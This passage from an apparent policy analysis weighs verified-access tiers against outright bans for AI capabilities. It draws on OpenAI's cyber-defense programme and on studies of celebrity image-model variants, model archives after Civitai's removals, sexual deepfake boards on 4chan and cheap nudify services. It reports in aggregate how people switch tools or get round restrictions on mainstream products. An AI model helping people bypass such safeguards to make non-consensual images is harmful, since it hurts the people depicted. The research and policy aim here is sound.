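The published evidence does not show how much misuse the programme prevents. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also credited Codex Security, a tool that scans code for flaws, with contributing to fixes for more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities, but that is a separate product and the figure is not evidence of how approved users behave. The application page, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, says without giving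 figures that the checks "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm" but are not expected to prevent all misuse. OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing how often approved and ordinary accounts break its rules, and by letting outsiders test whether applicants with false stories get approved.

OpenAI has already found one technical fault in its verification process. It removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to reapply. It did not say how many accounts were involved or whether anyone had misused them, and they may all have belonged to honest researchers.

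Other companies could use the same approach for images. A film studio might gain access by showing that it has an actor's consent, and lose it if it edited pictures of anyone else. Reviewing applications from millions of ordinary users would be much harder, so a general ban on these edits is more practical for a mass-market product.

### Image models of real people

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Users can then train a model further to make their own variant, often a small add-on that lets it reproduce a particular style or person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) measured how many variants on the model-sharing sites Civitai and Hugging Face depicted real people.

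On Civitai, 34,439 variants carried the tag "Celebrity", which uploaders used for models of real people. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one such variant, while one user had uploaded 975.

Hawkins and colleagues also labelled variants from two popular model families by hand. They found just over 2,000 that depicted real people, and 96% of these depicted women. Among the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" variants, 97 depicted women, and most of the subjects worked in film and television (46) or music (25). Some subjects were much less famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

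These figures do not count sexual images. About 15% of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy", and only 0.2% had the tag "nude". Of the variants labelled by hand, about 12% also counted as sexual, mostly because they depicted adult performers. The true share could be higher, because Civitai's ban on sexual depictions of real people gave uploaders reason to be discreet. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, and download counts do not measure how many images users made.

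### What happened when a site removed them

Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025 and removed models of real people in May. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) examined the wider market and found 23,947 image models on eight sites by May 2026 that were advertised for purposes hosting sites prohibit or restrict. This total counts each version and copy separately. It also includes many models of fictional characters, so it cannot be compared with the count of real people above.

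The day after Civitai's April announcement, a large batch of its models appeared on an archive site, making up about half of all the models in the study dated to that month. Most of this was copying, though Wang and colleagues call it a migration. Uploads to Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May, and only 12% of the models on the archive had been taken down from their original site.

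Removed models are easier to find in communities that look for them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people request and post sexual deepfakes. Users there shared nearly all their sexual models through one archive, and 63% of those models had been deleted from their original site at least once. This share is higher than the 12%, probably because people are more likely to link to an archive when the original is gone.

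Bans do cause some inconvenience. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 4chan user who complained that they could not find add-ons for two celebrities after Civitai's ban. The researchers also saw a brief rise in posts about models and other tools in July and August 2025, which they suggest may be displacement from Civitai. But their data start in June, after the ban, so they don't show how much people posted about such tools before it.

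### How easily people can switch

Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes on the 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. Downloadable models dominated, with the Stable Diffusion family accounting for 42% of the entirely AI-generated images and a model called Wan for 67% of the videos. The researchers saw only a few cases of people getting around the restrictions on mainstream products.

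Medeiros and colleagues found a larger role for mainstream products in a different 4chan community between June and November 2025. Grok accounted for 13% of model mentions there, slightly more than Stable Diffusion. A mention may be a complaint or a question, so this does not show that people made more images with Grok. The later study began after X had restricted Grok's edits, which may explain part of the difference.

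Cui and colleagues' software classed 56% of the deepfakes as showing people who were not celebrities. It was right for 88 of the 100 images the researchers checked, so the true share could be somewhat below half. Models of a particular person usually need a set of photos, which is one reason they mostly depict celebrities. Newer tools can work from a single photo, such as one from a classmate's social media account.

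Running a model at home still takes some skill and a suitable computer. In the community that Medeiros and colleagues studied, only 62 of 17,702 requests for images (0.4%) received a reply with an image or a tool. Their software probably missed some replies, but the gap between requests and replies suggests that many people wanted images they could not make themselves. Some people offer payment instead. Civitai users posted bounties for others to fulfil, mostly for reusable add-ons, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026).

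"Nudify" websites and apps make fake nudes much easier to create. The user uploads a photo and the service returns a fake nude, in some cases for as little as six US cents. Medeiros and colleagues found 54 such services mentioned in six Reddit communities devoted to sexual AI content. Two-thirds of the posts that mentioned one included a referral link, which can earn the poster free credits. Medeiros and colleagues also cite reports from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries of students using such tools on classmates.

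These services depend on companies that can set limits. Mentions of the most popular one fell sharply after October 2025, when its operator reserved the right to cancel users' credits. This suggests people advertise less when they have less to gain, although some switched to rival services and mentions do not measure use. Hosting companies matter too, since two of them offered 3,930 of the models studied by Wang and colleagues as online services, with no download needed.

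A ban on a mainstream product can therefore prevent a lot of casual misuse without stopping the heaviest users. Suppose 1,000 people would use such a product to undress someone. If 940 made one image each and 60 made ten each, they would make 1,540 images in total. After a ban, 700 of the casual users give up, 240 turn to a nudify service, and all 60 heavy users find another tool. The number of people making images falls by 70%, but the number of images falls by only 45%, to 840. Heavy users do exist, and the most prolific person on the board that Cui and colleagues studied posted 780 deepfakes.

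How much a downloadable alternative weakens a tier also depends on how capable a model the user needs. Stable Diffusion models, first released in 2022, are still good enough for people who want fake nudes, so blocking them from the newest image generator achieves little once they can use an older one. In cybersecurity, a newer model may find flaws that older ones miss, so restricting it to approved users can keep that advantage from attackers until a downloadable model catches up. When OpenAI launched its programme in February, it expected many models with strong cybersecurity skills, including downloadable ones, to be widely available soon.
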